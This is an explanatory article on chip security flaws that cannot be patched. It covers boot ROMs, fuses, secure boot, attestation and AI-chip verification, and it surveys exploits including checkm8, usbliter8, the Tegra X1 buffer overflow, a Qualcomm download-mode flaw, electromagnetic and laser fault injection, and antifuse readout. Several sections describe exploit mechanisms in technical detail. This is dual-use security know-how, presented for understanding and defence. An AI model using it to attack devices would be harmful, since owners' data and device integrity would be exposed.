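# Hardware vulnerabilities that cannot be patched after a chip is made

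## What a chip fixes at manufacture and what can still be updated

A hardware vulnerability is a security flaw in a computer chip itself, not in the programs that run on it. Manufacturers repair most security flaws with updates, but an update can change only rewritable memory. Something the update cannot change must also check it first, or an attacker could send one too. A chip that checks its own software therefore always contains a part that cannot be changed after manufacture, and any mistake in that part is permanent. Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console, had such a mistake in its start-up code. According to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats to embedded devices, only newly manufactured consoles could get the fix.

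AI processors contain the same kind of fixed part. Cloud customers can use it to check what a remote machine is running before sending it private data, and proposals for verifying how companies or states develop AI would also rely on it.

### From power-on to a signed statement

The start-up sequence is easiest to follow on an open design such as CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source security block that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors. The specification for each step is public.

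When the chip powers on, a small processor inside the Caliptra block starts with the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which the factory fixes in read-only memory. This code clears the working memory and tests each cryptographic function on a problem with a known answer. It also reads fuses, which are memory bits that can be written once and never reset. The fuses hold a secret unique to the chip, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the manufacturer's public keys, a few bits for revoking those keys, and a security version number. That number rises when the manufacturer makes a security update to the firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip and is mostly stored in rewritable memory. The boot ROM derives an identity key from the unique secret, then wipes the secret from its working storage.

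The firmware comes with public keys and signatures. The boot ROM hashes the manufacturer's keys and compares the result with the hash in the fuses; if the two differ, the boot fails. Storing a hash instead of the keys saves many fuses, since the hash takes 48 bytes and a single one of the newer quantum-resistant keys takes 2,592. The boot ROM then checks whether the manufacturer has revoked the key in use, and verifies signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner. The signatures cover only a short header, but the header contains the hash of a table of contents, which in turn contains a hash of each piece of firmware, so changing the table or any piece of firmware causes a mismatch. The firmware's security version number must also be at least as high as the one in the fuses. This guards against rollback, in which a chip is returned to older firmware that has known flaws but would pass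 every other check because its signature is genuine.

In this process, called secure boot, each piece of code checks the signature of the next before running it. The root of trust is the hardware, code and secrets at the start. The rest of the system must rely on them because nothing earlier checks them.

Before Caliptra's boot ROM runs the first updatable code, it also measures that code by recording its hash, along with facts such as the version number and whether debugging is on. It combines this record with the chip's secret material to make a new key pair, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The ROM then signs a certificate for the new key, locks the record against change and jumps to the updatable code, which repeats the process for the main firmware.

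Once running, the main firmware can produce a remote attestation, a signed statement to a distant party identifying the chip's hardware and the code it runs. The attestation key, a private key unique to the chip, signs the statement, and a chain of certificates links the key to the manufacturer. Secure boot alone would not help the distant party much, because over a network it can't distinguish a chip that refuses bad firmware from one that no longer can. Attestation is only as trustworthy as the boot ROM, however, because a compromised boot ROM could record the hash of legitimate firmware and run something else.

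AI chips follow the same outline, as far as outsiders can tell. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used for AI. Nvidia publishes few details, so they instrumented the open parts of its drivers, intercepted calls in the closed parts and compared the results with the company's patents. On their account, a security processor goes through secure boot early on, then checks Nvidia's signatures on the firmware for the processor that manages the GPU. The factory burns a device identity key into the fuses, and the chip signs its attestation reports with a key that traces back to identities in the silicon. Nvidia's talk and patents differ on which of two internal processors does the attesting. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but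 the discrepancy illustrates how little outsiders can inspect.

Attestation is often used to verify a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one that spans an Intel processor and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The Intel processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's software cannot read or alter it. Traffic to and between the GPUs is encrypted, and each GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Prompts, outputs and model weights stay protected while the machine processes them, provided that the keys and measurements from the first moments after power-on are sound.

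### Where each part gets its contents

Masks, the stencils a factory uses to print circuits onto silicon, fix both a chip's logic gates and its boot ROM. The H100's encryption circuits are an example of such logic. An iPhone's boot ROM holds the public key that verifies the next stage of start-up, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*. Documentation in Open Se Cura, an open-source project, describes the boot ROM of the OpenTitan security chip as "baked" into the metal masks. To change a single instruction in the boot ROM, the manufacturer has to change a mask and make new chips. The revised version is called a new stepping.

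Updates also can't add circuits that a chip's masks left out, so older GPUs can't gain hardware protections introduced in later generations. NVIDIA added firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection (disturbing a chip's power, clock or circuits so that it makes a mistake, such as skipping a check) during its Turing and Ampere generations. It didn't put a root of trust on the GPU die until Hopper, the generation of the H100.

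Fuses are written later, mostly in the factory, though some designs let the owner write a few. Some fuse values, such as the H100's identity key, should never change. Others are meant to change once. In Caliptra, setting a bit in the revocation fuses permanently disables the matching manufacturer key.

Flash memory is rewritable and keeps its contents without power. In most modern computers it holds the firmware that starts the main processor, according to the 2017 draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* from NIST, the US standards institute. The flash is often a separate component, and OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* notes that the most advanced manufacturing processes may not offer flash on the chip. When the flash is separate, someone with access to the circuit board can rewrite the firmware without tampering with the processor, which is why the firmware's signature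 is checked at start-up.

Microcode is a layer of control code inside a processor, below the instructions that ordinary programs use. The processor starts with a version from its internal ROM, and Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* explains that a reset generally clears any newer one. The machine therefore has to load the update again each time it starts, preferably from flash before the first firmware instruction runs, or else from the operating system. One such update added a control called IA32_SPEC_CTRL to processors already in use. It lets software restrict speculative execution, in which the processor guesses which instructions will be needed and runs them early.

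Intel's original Pentium gave wrong answers to some divisions and could not take microcode updates. The open-source firmware project coreboot notes that such an update could have fixed the flaw. Processors from the Pentium Pro onwards can take them. Whether a flaw is permanent may therefore depend less on the flaw itself than on whether the designers included a way to update the chip, though attackers can also target the update mechanism.

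### Why designers make the root of trust unchangeable

An attacker who could rewrite the root of trust would control everything that depends on it. The attacker could replace the manufacturer's public key with another, and the chip would then accept malicious firmware and attest that nothing was wrong. No later check would catch this. One reason NIST gives for trusting such a component is that "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Microchip's *Immutable Root of Trust (IRT)* draws the usual conclusion that the first stage in the chain of trust must have immutable firmware.

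NIST also accepts a root of trust that can change, provided that something verifies the authenticity of each change beforehand. The verifying code then needs protection too, and if it can also change, something must verify its changes. This chain has to end at code that nobody can alter. GCVE's *Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code*, an entry in a catalogue of design weaknesses, recommends that designers provide ways to patch boot ROM, such as spare fuses, but rates such measures only moderately effective because part of the code that authenticates patches can never be patched.

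Making a chip's root of trust immutable stops attackers from changing it, but also stops the manufacturer from repairing it. MITRE points out that if the root of trust contains a flaw, nobody can correct the code or replace compromised keys, and owners may have to take devices out of service. Spare keys help only partly. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* provides four slots for each of two types of signing key, so that if one key leaks, the manufacturer can mark it invalid in every chip it makes from then on. This does not protect chips made before the leak was discovered.

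Designers can reduce the risk of unpatchable bugs by keeping the fixed part small. OpenTitan keeps its boot ROM as simple as possible for this reason, and in a design for use inside larger chips it even calls the unpatchable portion "guaranteed" free of bugs, which is better read as a target. Caliptra is also deliberately minimal, but its boot ROM still handles seventeen kinds of command before any firmware has loaded, as well as debug-unlock procedures and several signature schemes. Each has a good reason to be there, but each adds code that must be correct when the chip is made.

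### Unpatchable, unpatched and hidden flaws

An unpatchable flaw is in a part of a chip that no firmware or software update can change, so a full repair requires a new chip. The flaw does not have to be a bug in code. MITRE's other example is the Siemens S7-1500 line of industrial controllers, where every unit has a security chip containing the same cryptographic material. Someone who uses the security chip from one controller can forge firmware for another, and no update can give the units already sold separate secrets.

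Many flaws persist for years without meeting this definition. When NIST released its final guidelines in 2018, it observed that a device's firmware may be updated rarely or never during its lifetime. If a fix exists and the owner has not installed it, the device is merely unpatched. The difference may not matter to an attacker, but it should matter to a remote party, which can require the update and check for the new version in the next attestation.

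Some circuit flaws stay in the silicon but can be worked around with an update. Suppose that two operations leak data when they overlap. New microcode, or a new operating system, could stop the leak by forcing them to run one after the other. This usually slows the chip, and Intel warns that parts of some microcode updates may affect performance. The repair is tolerable for an owner who wants the protection. It is weaker against a hostile owner, because the microcode update vanishes at a reset and the owner could choose not to load it again. Whether anyone else would notice depends on whether the attestation covers the microcode version.

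### Three attackers

How much a flaw matters depends on who can exploit it, and three kinds of attacker recur in the evidence. The weakest is a remote attacker who has only software access, either over a network or as a paying customer on a shared machine. This attacker may gain high privileges but cannot plug in a cable or open a case, and so cannot exploit boot ROM flaws that require physical access.

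An owner with full software control is much stronger. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model assumes that such a person can control the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), load different firmware onto the GPU, and remove the GPU from the machine. For the most valuable secrets, the architecture document for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* assumes an even stronger attacker, who controls all changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own privileged firmware, which leaves only the parts fixed at manufacture as a defence.

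Security engineering mostly protects owners from other people. But when a verifier, the party that checks whether a chip owner keeps to a rule or agreement, has to rely on the owner's chip, the owner is the potential attacker. The owner has the hardware for years, and may be a company or a state with a laboratory.

An owner with laboratory tools can inject faults through the clock, the supply voltage, electromagnetic pulses or light, and can infer secrets from a chip's power use. CHIPS Alliance judges that someone "proficient", a grade below expert, could use such faults to interfere with the boot ROM. It counts these attacks as in scope as long as the chip's package stays closed, but it only strongly recommends countermeasures and leaves the physical design to whoever builds the Caliptra block into a product. Opening the package to probe the circuits inside is out of scope for both Caliptra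 and Nvidia. Gu and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that such work is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That is a fair argument about a thief with one stolen GPU, but an owner with ten thousand of them can sacrifice some. How much the owner gains depends on whether the secret inside one chip is of any use on the others.

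## Flaws in the boot code stored in read-only memory

If an attacker can get the boot ROM to run their own instructions, secure boot fails, because those instructions control what the chip loads next and whether its signature is checked. The manufacturer's key is still in the fuses and the checking routine still works, but the attacker's code can skip the check. The attacker may also be able to read the secrets in the fuses, because a boot ROM normally blocks access to them just before it hands over control, and the attacker's code can run before then.

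Recovery modes make such bugs more likely in boot ROMs, which are otherwise short programs that deal with little outside input. When the firmware in flash is damaged, the boot ROM is the only working code left, so manufacturers usually give it a recovery mode that accepts replacement firmware or repair commands over a cable. The boot ROM then needs a driver for the cable, and the driver has to handle untrusted data before any signature check. All the attacks on phone and console chips described below use a recovery mode.

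### A USB controller that loses its place

*Introducing usbliter8*, published in June 2026 by the security company Paradigm Shift, describes an attack on the boot ROMs of Apple's A12 and A13 chips and two related Apple Watch chips. These chips are in iPhones from the XS and XR to the 11 series, several iPads, and a desktop monitor, according to 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*.

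The flaw starts in the Synopsys-designed USB controller, which writes incoming data straight into memory. Under the USB standard, each request to a device begins with a setup packet of exactly eight bytes. The controller stores up to three of these in a row, moving its write address forward after each one by the amount it has just stored. When a fourth packet arrives, it moves the address back by 24 bytes, the size of three packets, which should return it to the start of the buffer.

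But the controller also accepts shorter packets, which it stores in units of four bytes. Three four-byte packets move the address forward by only 12 bytes, but the controller still moves it back by 24, leaving it 12 bytes before the start of the buffer. Each repetition moves it back another 12 bytes, into memory that the boot ROM uses for other things.

Whether this error matters depends on the boot ROM's code. On the older A11, Apple's USB driver resets the address to its starting value after every packet, so the error never builds up. The drivers in the A12 and A13 boot ROMs don't do this. Both chips also have a filter that can limit which parts of memory the USB controller can reach, but their boot ROMs leave it in bypass mode. From the A14 onwards, the boot ROM appears to set the filter correctly, which blocks the stray writes even if the controller still miscounts.

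The A12 therefore lacked a protection that its predecessor, the A11, had. A programmer who didn't know about the controller's error could easily have thought the A11's reset was redundant, though Apple may have had another reason for the change. A newer generation of a chip can introduce an unpatchable flaw as well as remove one, and newer defences don't always prevent attackers from exploiting it. The A13's boot ROM uses pointer authentication, which attaches a cryptographic check to the stored addresses that tell the processor where to continue. Paradigm Shift needed a longer attack to bypass this check, but succeeded.

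The A11 is safe from usbliter8 but vulnerable to checkm8, an attack that a researcher known as axi0mX released in 2019. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for vulnerability reports, attribute checkm8 to a use-after-free. This is a software bug in which code keeps using memory after releasing it, and it does not involve the controller's arithmetic. Checkm8 affects the A5 to the A11, which covers the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Together, the two flaws affect every numbered generation from the A5 to the A13.

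Both attacks require someone to connect a cable while the device is in recovery mode. The effects of checkm8 also disappear at a restart. Neither the attacker nor Apple can rewrite the boot ROM, so the next ordinary start runs the original code, which checks everything again. These limits hinder a thief or a border guard, who would need the device in hand each time, but hardly affect the owner. CERT gave checkm8 a base severity of 5.6 out of 10 on a scale where flaws score lower if they need local access, so the score understates the risk for anyone trying to secure the device against its owner.

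Controlling an iPhone's start-up does not by itself unlock the user's data, because the Secure Enclave, a separate processor within the chip, protects the keys. Apple says the Enclave has its own boot ROM, which copies the Enclave's operating system into protected memory and checks its hash and signature before running it. Hatleback and colleagues note that a checkm8 attacker without the owner's PIN or fingerprint cannot access what the Enclave protects.

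The risk from usbliter8 is less settled. 9to5Mac infers that passcodes and encrypted data remain secure in practice. Paradigm Shift, as quoted by 9to5Mac, is more guarded, saying that the attack does not affect the Enclave itself but "opens up wider attack vectors" against it. Nobody had demonstrated an attack on the Enclave through those vectors when Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* appeared. The exploit removes one layer of defence. An attacker who controls the main processor can send the Enclave anything that processor can send, so the Enclave's own code has to withstand it.

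### Coding errors in recovery modes

The flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch, was an ordinary programming mistake. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) reconstructs the boot code from a copy extracted from a chip. A Tegra enters recovery mode if it finds no valid firmware or if someone holds down the right buttons. Nvidia left this mode available in finished products but required every recovery command to carry a valid signature or authentication code.

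The boot ROM also has to answer routine USB queries, which carry no signature. One requests the device's status, and the correct reply is two bytes long. For most queries, the code limits its reply to the data it has. For three kinds, it uses the length requested by the connected computer, up to 65,535 bytes, and copies that many bytes into a much smaller buffer. The copy can overwrite the stack, where the processor records what to do next.

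Ordinary software has had defences against this kind of error for years. Temkin lists several that the Tegra boot ROM lacks, including markers that reveal a damaged stack and a rule against running data as code. Temkin supposes that the designers omitted them to save memory and reduce complexity. Designers keep boot ROMs small so that they contain fewer bugs, but omitting defences leaves a boot ROM more vulnerable to any bugs that remain.

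Because the attacker's code runs before the boot ROM has locked anything, it can read the secrets in the fuses and then load any software at the processor's highest privilege level. Temkin published early, partly because another group had announced it would sell a similar exploit.

Small corrections stored in fuses can patch the Tegra's boot ROM, but The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported that the chip accepts them only in the factory. According to Temkin, this is because the factory burns another fuse to mark the chip as a production unit, which cuts off access to the fuses that hold the patches. Only newly made consoles could therefore get a fix. The lock stops attackers from writing their own boot ROM patches, which would let them attack the chip without needing a bug.

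Eight years later, Qualcomm had a similar problem. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026), an advisory from Kaspersky's industrial research team, describes a flaw in the boot ROMs of seven Qualcomm chip series. The flaw, CVE-2026-25262, lets an attacker write chosen data to a chosen address in memory. The boot ROM has an emergency download mode that lets repair shops revive a dead device by sending it a utility program signed by Qualcomm. The program arrives in pieces, and Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) traces the flaw to the code that verifies them.

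The affected chips include some used in budget phones, and modems for industrial equipment, bank terminals and cars. Kaspersky warns that other Qualcomm chips may have the flaw too. Qualcomm acknowledged the report in April 2025 and has promised that future chips will not have the flaw. Kaspersky says repairing existing devices is "fundamentally impossible".

Kaspersky ICS CERT rates the complexity of the attack as high, while Kaspersky's general account warns that a few minutes with the device are enough. Both can be true, because an attack can be hard to develop but quick to carry out. The sources disagree more seriously about how long the effects last. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, warns in a notice of "deep firmware-level persistence". Kaspersky's researchers, who found the flaw, could not confirm that malicious code survives in the device's permanent storage, and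 Kaspersky advises owners to clear it by cutting the power completely. The researchers' result deserves more weight than ADGM's summary in a list of security bulletins, but it doesn't rule out persistence, and someone who still has access to the device can repeat the attack.

### Correct code that fails under a fault

A boot ROM can also fail when its code contains no mistake. Ledger makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency. Its research team, Ledger Donjon, had long used fault injection against simple microcontrollers. The team's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes trying the same technique on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300, a modern processor used in many Android phones. TSMC makes the chip on an advanced 4-nanometre process.

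When the Dimensity's boot ROM finds no valid firmware, it offers commands for diagnosis and repair, including two that read and write memory. The boot ROM checks each requested address against a short list of permitted ones and refuses all others. Ledger Donjon's researchers used an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the processor during this check, so that it sometimes let a forbidden request through. The attack did not rely on a bug in the check.

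By luck, one early fault made the chip send out the entire contents of its boot ROM, along with the memory the boot ROM was using. This gave the researchers the code they needed to plan the rest. They started in February 2025 and were running their own code at the highest privilege level in the first days of May.

Repeating the attack takes far less time. Ledger Donjon puts the success rate at 0.1% to 1% per try, at about one try a second. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* tries on average, which is 100 to 1,000 tries, or roughly 2 to 17 minutes. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that they all fail.

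| Time spent | Tries | Chance of success at 0.1% per try | Chance of success at 1% per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 97% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who wants a 95% chance needs about five minutes at the higher rate and fifty at the lower.

A low success rate gives little protection when an attacker can simply restart the chip after a failed try. At one try per second, the average wait would exceed a week only if *p*, the chance that a try succeeds, fell to around one in a million. Designers can lower *p* by making the chip repeat an important check, so that an attacker needs two faults in the same run. If the faults were independent, a 0.1% chance of causing each one would make *p* one in a million, for an average wait of nearly 12 days. With a 1% chance for each, *p* would be one in ten thousand and the average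 wait would be under three hours. An attacker who learns to cause both faults reliably would need less time than either estimate.

*Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) describes a series of attacks on Microchip's secure elements, which are chips designed to guard keys. Ledger Donjon reported an attack on one model in 2020 that needed a single laser fault, and another on its successor in 2021 that needed two. Microchip responded with a revision that had new countermeasures, and Hériveaux found three more vulnerabilities in it. All the versions used the same circuits and differed only in their ROM. Hériveaux traces the weakness to the chip's rewritable memory, which new ROM code could shield but not replace.

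MediaTek told Ledger Donjon that electromagnetic fault injection is "out of scope" for the Dimensity 7300. The company designed the chip for consumer products, not for finance or for hardware security modules (dedicated devices that guard keys), and did not specifically harden it against such attacks. MediaTek believes that makers of products with higher security requirements, such as hardware wallets, should add their own countermeasures. Ledger Donjon argues that phones get lost and stolen, so their designers cannot reasonably ignore physical attacks.

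Ledger sells the kind of product its researchers recommend, but the success rate they measured does not depend on that commercial interest. In its reply, MediaTek fairly described what it was selling. Problems arise when someone relies on a chip for a purpose its manufacturer excluded. A phone maker cannot add a second check to MediaTek's boot ROM, though it can add a separate secure chip.

### Intel's chipset key

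Each attack described so far gives control of one device at a time. A flaw in Intel's chipsets caused wider alarm because it threatened a key shared by many chips. These chipsets contain a small separate computer, the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), which serves as a root of trust for the machine. *Behind The Scenes Of Intel Security And Manageability Engine* (Hasarfaty, 2019), a presentation by Intel security researchers, states that the CSME's boot ROM has no patch mechanism after tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacturing.

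In 2020 the security company Positive Technologies publicized a flaw in how this engine starts. Its *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* estimated that most chipsets Intel had released in the previous five years were vulnerable. The cause resembles the one in Apple's A12. The CSME has a filter to keep other devices out of its memory, but the company's later *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes a race condition during hardware startup. For a short time the protection is not fully in place, and a device that writes to the engine's memory then can interfere with the boot ROM.

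This was alarming because of the chipset key, from which other data-protection keys derive. Intel burns a different chipset key into each chip's fuses in encrypted form, but the hardware key that encrypts it is the same for a whole generation of chipsets. The Register (2020) reported the researchers' warning that anyone who extracted the hardware key could undermine Intel's root of trust on many products at once. According to Positive Technologies, an attacker with a machine's decrypted keys could read its encrypted data and forge its attestation to pass off another computer as the original, and nobody could detect the theft.

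Positive Technologies' later work supports part of this. Its researchers used the flaw to read out the boot ROM on one Intel platform, but the race was too unreliable for them to build a working attack on the keys. They instead obtained the shared hardware key by combining fault injection with a design mistake in the circuit that stores keys. This worked on two generations of Intel's low-power Atom chips, and one chip from each generation was enough. To use the shared key against a machine, an attacker must still extract that machine's encrypted fuse contents. The company argues that the boot ROM flaw and the key-storage mistake together would expose every affected platform, which is plausible but goes beyond what it demonstrated.

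Intel knew of no real-world attacks. It advised that current firmware should mitigate local attacks, but that physical attacks might still be possible where the computer's manufacturer had not supported hardware protection against rollback. Positive Technologies maintained that no firmware update could fix the flaw. The two positions are closer than they sound, because an update can block the ways an attacker reaches the vulnerable moment during boot but cannot remove that moment from the chip. If the machine accepts older firmware, its owner can undo this protection by reinstalling an older version.

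### Signature algorithms that an update cannot replace

A discovery in mathematics might also make a boot ROM insecure. Its signature check is useful only while nobody can forge a signature without the private key, and the manufacturer decides before tape-out which signature algorithms the boot ROM supports. The Tegra X1's recovery mode accepts only commands authenticated with RSA, a long-established signature method, or AES-CMAC, which relies on a shared secret key. Some chips also build the algorithms into circuits. For example, Positive Technologies found dedicated blocks for RSA and hashing in Intel's CSME.

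If an attacker learned to forge signatures under the algorithm in a boot ROM, the boot ROM would accept the attacker's firmware while working as designed. Revoking the manufacturer's key would not help, because the same method would work against a replacement key of the same type. The manufacturer could update the later boot stages to use a better algorithm, but the boot ROM would still accept a forged first stage that omitted the new checks.

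This would be worse than usbliter8 or the Tegra flaw in two ways. An attacker might not need a cable, only some way to write to the flash, which could be possible over a network. The forged firmware would also survive a restart, because it would pass the boot ROM's check each time.

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that internet security relies on while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, so their statement does not show that any boot ROM is affected. They said that the weaknesses do not extend to NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms intended to resist quantum computers, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. An operator can move a server to the new standards by changing its software, but a boot ROM that supports only older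 algorithms will keep using them until someone replaces the chip.

A newer signature algorithm is not necessarily safer to build permanently into a chip. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but a chip whose boot ROM supported only HAWK could not have switched to another scheme.

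Designers can guard against a break in one signature scheme by including two based on unrelated mathematics, though this adds code that must be correct at tape-out. If the boot ROM requires valid signatures under both schemes, an attacker has to break both. If it accepts either, the chip is only as secure as the weaker scheme, unless the designers included a fuse that can switch that scheme off.

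## Fuses and counters that can be written only once

Every chip made from the same masks has the same boot ROM, so values that differ between chips, or that have to change after a chip leaves the factory, must be stored elsewhere. The ones that secure boot depends on usually go into fuses.

A conventional fuse is a thin strip of conducting material. To write a bit, the chip drives enough current through the strip to break it or sharply raise its resistance. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and the chip writes it by applying a voltage high enough to form a conducting path through it. Neither change can be reversed, so a bit can go from 0 to 1 but not back to 0. A sensing circuit reads either type by testing how easily current passes.

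Flash memory stores a bit as trapped electric charge that can be removed later, but its cells take extra manufacturing steps. Antifuses are inexpensive and need no extra masks, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*. Designers of advanced processors without on-chip flash can therefore use antifuses for small amounts of critical data and store the rest on a separate flash chip.

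### Caliptra's fuse budget

CHIPS Alliance gives these sizes for the main security fuses in Caliptra:

| Contents | Bits | Time of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the chip's unique secret | 512 | In the factory |
| Extra randomness from the owner | 256 | After sale |
| Hash of the manufacturer's public keys | 384 | In the factory |
| Revoked elliptic-curve keys | 4 | After sale |
| Revoked LMS keys (quantum-resistant) | 32 | After sale |
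| Revoked ML-DSA keys (quantum-resistant) | 4 | After sale |
| Lowest acceptable firmware version | 128 | After sale |

These add up to only 165 bytes. The entries marked "after sale" also depend on the factory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* notes that fuse memory can be written later only in the parts the factory has not locked.

Caliptra's firmware needs an elliptic-curve signature and a quantum-resistant one, either LMS or ML-DSA. With one revocation bit per key, a chip can record 36 revocations if it uses LMS, or 8 if it uses ML-DSA. The elliptic-curve keys are the tighter limit, because the manufacturer can replace a leaked one only three times. Revoking a fourth elliptic-curve key would leave none valid, and the chip would reject all firmware, including the manufacturer's own.

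Caliptra's rules make no exception for the last key, but those of Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a processor for robots, do. Thor holds 16 keys, and Nvidia's *PKC Key Revocation* explains that only the first 15 can be revoked. This prevents anyone from disabling a Thor by revoking all its keys, but the chip will continue to accept the last key even if it leaks.

Fuses sometimes fail, so CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* recommends storing each of the 32 LMS bits twice, which leaves room for only 16 keys unless the hardware provides its own redundancy. An error-correcting code would normally need fewer fuses than duplication, but burning another data bit later could require some of the code's check bits to return to 0, which a burned fuse cannot do. The same document describes a layout with several slots for key hashes, each with its own revocation bits. The limit of four elliptic-curve keys then applies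 to each slot, so a chip with spare slots might support more than four in total.

Ordinary binary doesn't work for the version number because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) means clearing two bits, and a burned fuse can't be cleared. Burning only the third bit would give 111, which is 7. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* therefore requires the number to equal the count of burned bits. With 128 bits, the minimum version can rise at most 128 times. Microchip uses the same method in a counter with 255 fuses, which can count no higher than a single rewritable byte.

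For redundancy, CHIPS Alliance recommends three copies of each version bit, which takes 384 fuses for the full 128 version increases. A chipmaker that set aside only 128 fuses would get 42 increases with three copies, or 64 with two. In the main Caliptra specification, CHIPS Alliance (2024) sets 64 as the minimum and expects manufacturers to use the feature sparingly. At one increase a month, 128 increases would last more than ten years, 64 just over five, and 42 three and a half.

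Other firmware on the same chip may have far fewer fuse bits. An example configuration in the anti-rollback specification gives each additional component eight. CHIPS Alliance considers running out rare, because a release can have a higher version number than the minimum it imposes. Version 10 could still allow a return to version 7, for example. But the specification also requires a component's version number to fit within the fuse range. With eight bits, the numbers run out after eight increases, even if the minimum has never risen.

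When a counter is full, the chip keeps enforcing the highest minimum version the counter can record. Caliptra would still reject firmware below version 128, but could never use the counter to reject version 128. If that release had a flaw, an attacker could reinstall it after any later fix. The manufacturer could revoke the key that signed it, but this would also block everything else signed with that key and use up one of the few revocations available.

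A manufacturer can also waste fuses by mistake. If it signs a release that sets the minimum version too high, chips that install it will permanently refuse any release numbered below that minimum. An owner can keep the minimum from rising by never installing the update. Caliptra's attestation certificates include both the fuse value and the running firmware's version, so a verifier can see that the owner has not updated.

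Another fuse turns off rollback protection for systems that handle it elsewhere. Burning it on a finished product would permanently weaken the chip, so controlling who can write fuses is as important as who can read them. AMD's Milan server processors lacked write protection on fuses.

### Secrets that cannot be replaced

If a chip's secret seed leaks, the manufacturer cannot give the chip a new one. Caliptra can only erase the seed by burning every bit to 1, which also destroys the chip's identity.

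Caliptra's fuses hold the seed in encrypted form, but the decryption key is part of the circuit design, so it is the same in every chip of that design. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone could take one chip apart and extract this key undetected, and tells designers to expect its value to fall to zero within "a number of quarters".

Caliptra offers a partial remedy by mixing the owner's extra randomness with the seed to make a second identity key, which someone who copied the seed before delivery cannot derive. This works only if the owner registers the new key securely when the chip arrives and the attacker cannot read the fuses later. The second key protects an honest owner from a dishonest supplier, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the owner, because the owner may be able to extract both the seed and the randomness.

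### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller with secure boot, and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from its antifuses within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries, all requiring physical access, and paid the full $20,000 for each.

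The security company IOActive read the antifuses directly. Its team used a focused ion beam, a tool for cutting and imaging chips, with passive voltage contrast, a technique engineers normally use to find out why a chip has failed. Parts of the circuit look brighter or darker depending on their electrical connections. Neighbouring cells share a contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of the two holds a 1. Raspberry Pi describes the extraction as almost demonstrated.

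In a random key, a quarter of the pairs contain two zeros, and the attacker learns both bits of those pairs. Each of the other pairs could be 01, 10 or 11, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits per pair, instead of 2. A 128-bit key has 64 pairs, so the attack leaves about 76 bits to guess. That is still a huge search, but under Caliptra's threat model, any cryptographic algorithm with less than 128 bits of security counts as having none.

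Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit as a pair, either 01 or 10. All the pairs then look alike to the current attack, though the secret takes up twice as many cells. Because an attacker might use the ion beam to alter the circuit and separate the cells, the company also recommends filling a larger block with such pairs and hashing the block to obtain the secret. The attacker would then have to recover the whole block accurately. IOActive had not tested other antifuse designs or manufacturing processes, but Raspberry Pi reports a belief that the attack technique applies broadly.

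Under Caliptra's specification, someone may be able to read a chip's fuses, but doing so must ruin the chip. A thief in the supply chain would then have to replace the ruined chip with a counterfeit. An owner who can spare a chip would not need to replace it, and could use the secret from its fuses in ordinary software to sign statements that appear to come from the chip.

### Correct fuses that give a wrong reading

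Aedan Cullen's winning entry disturbed how the chip read its antifuses, without altering the antifuses themselves. Early in start-up, a circuit in the RP2350 reads the security settings. To detect power faults, it also reads a known value at nearly the same time as each important read, on the assumption that a fault would corrupt both. But if the antifuse memory loses power, it may keep returning the last value it read successfully. If that was the known value, the check passes and the chip uses that value as its security settings.

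The value Raspberry Pi had chosen is also a valid combination of settings. It switches the chip to its alternative processor cores and allows debugging, so an attacker can read out the secret even though the antifuses still hold the setting that forbids debugging. If Raspberry Pi had chosen a known value that decoded to a locked state, the same fault might have been harmless. Raspberry Pi had no mitigation for chips already made.

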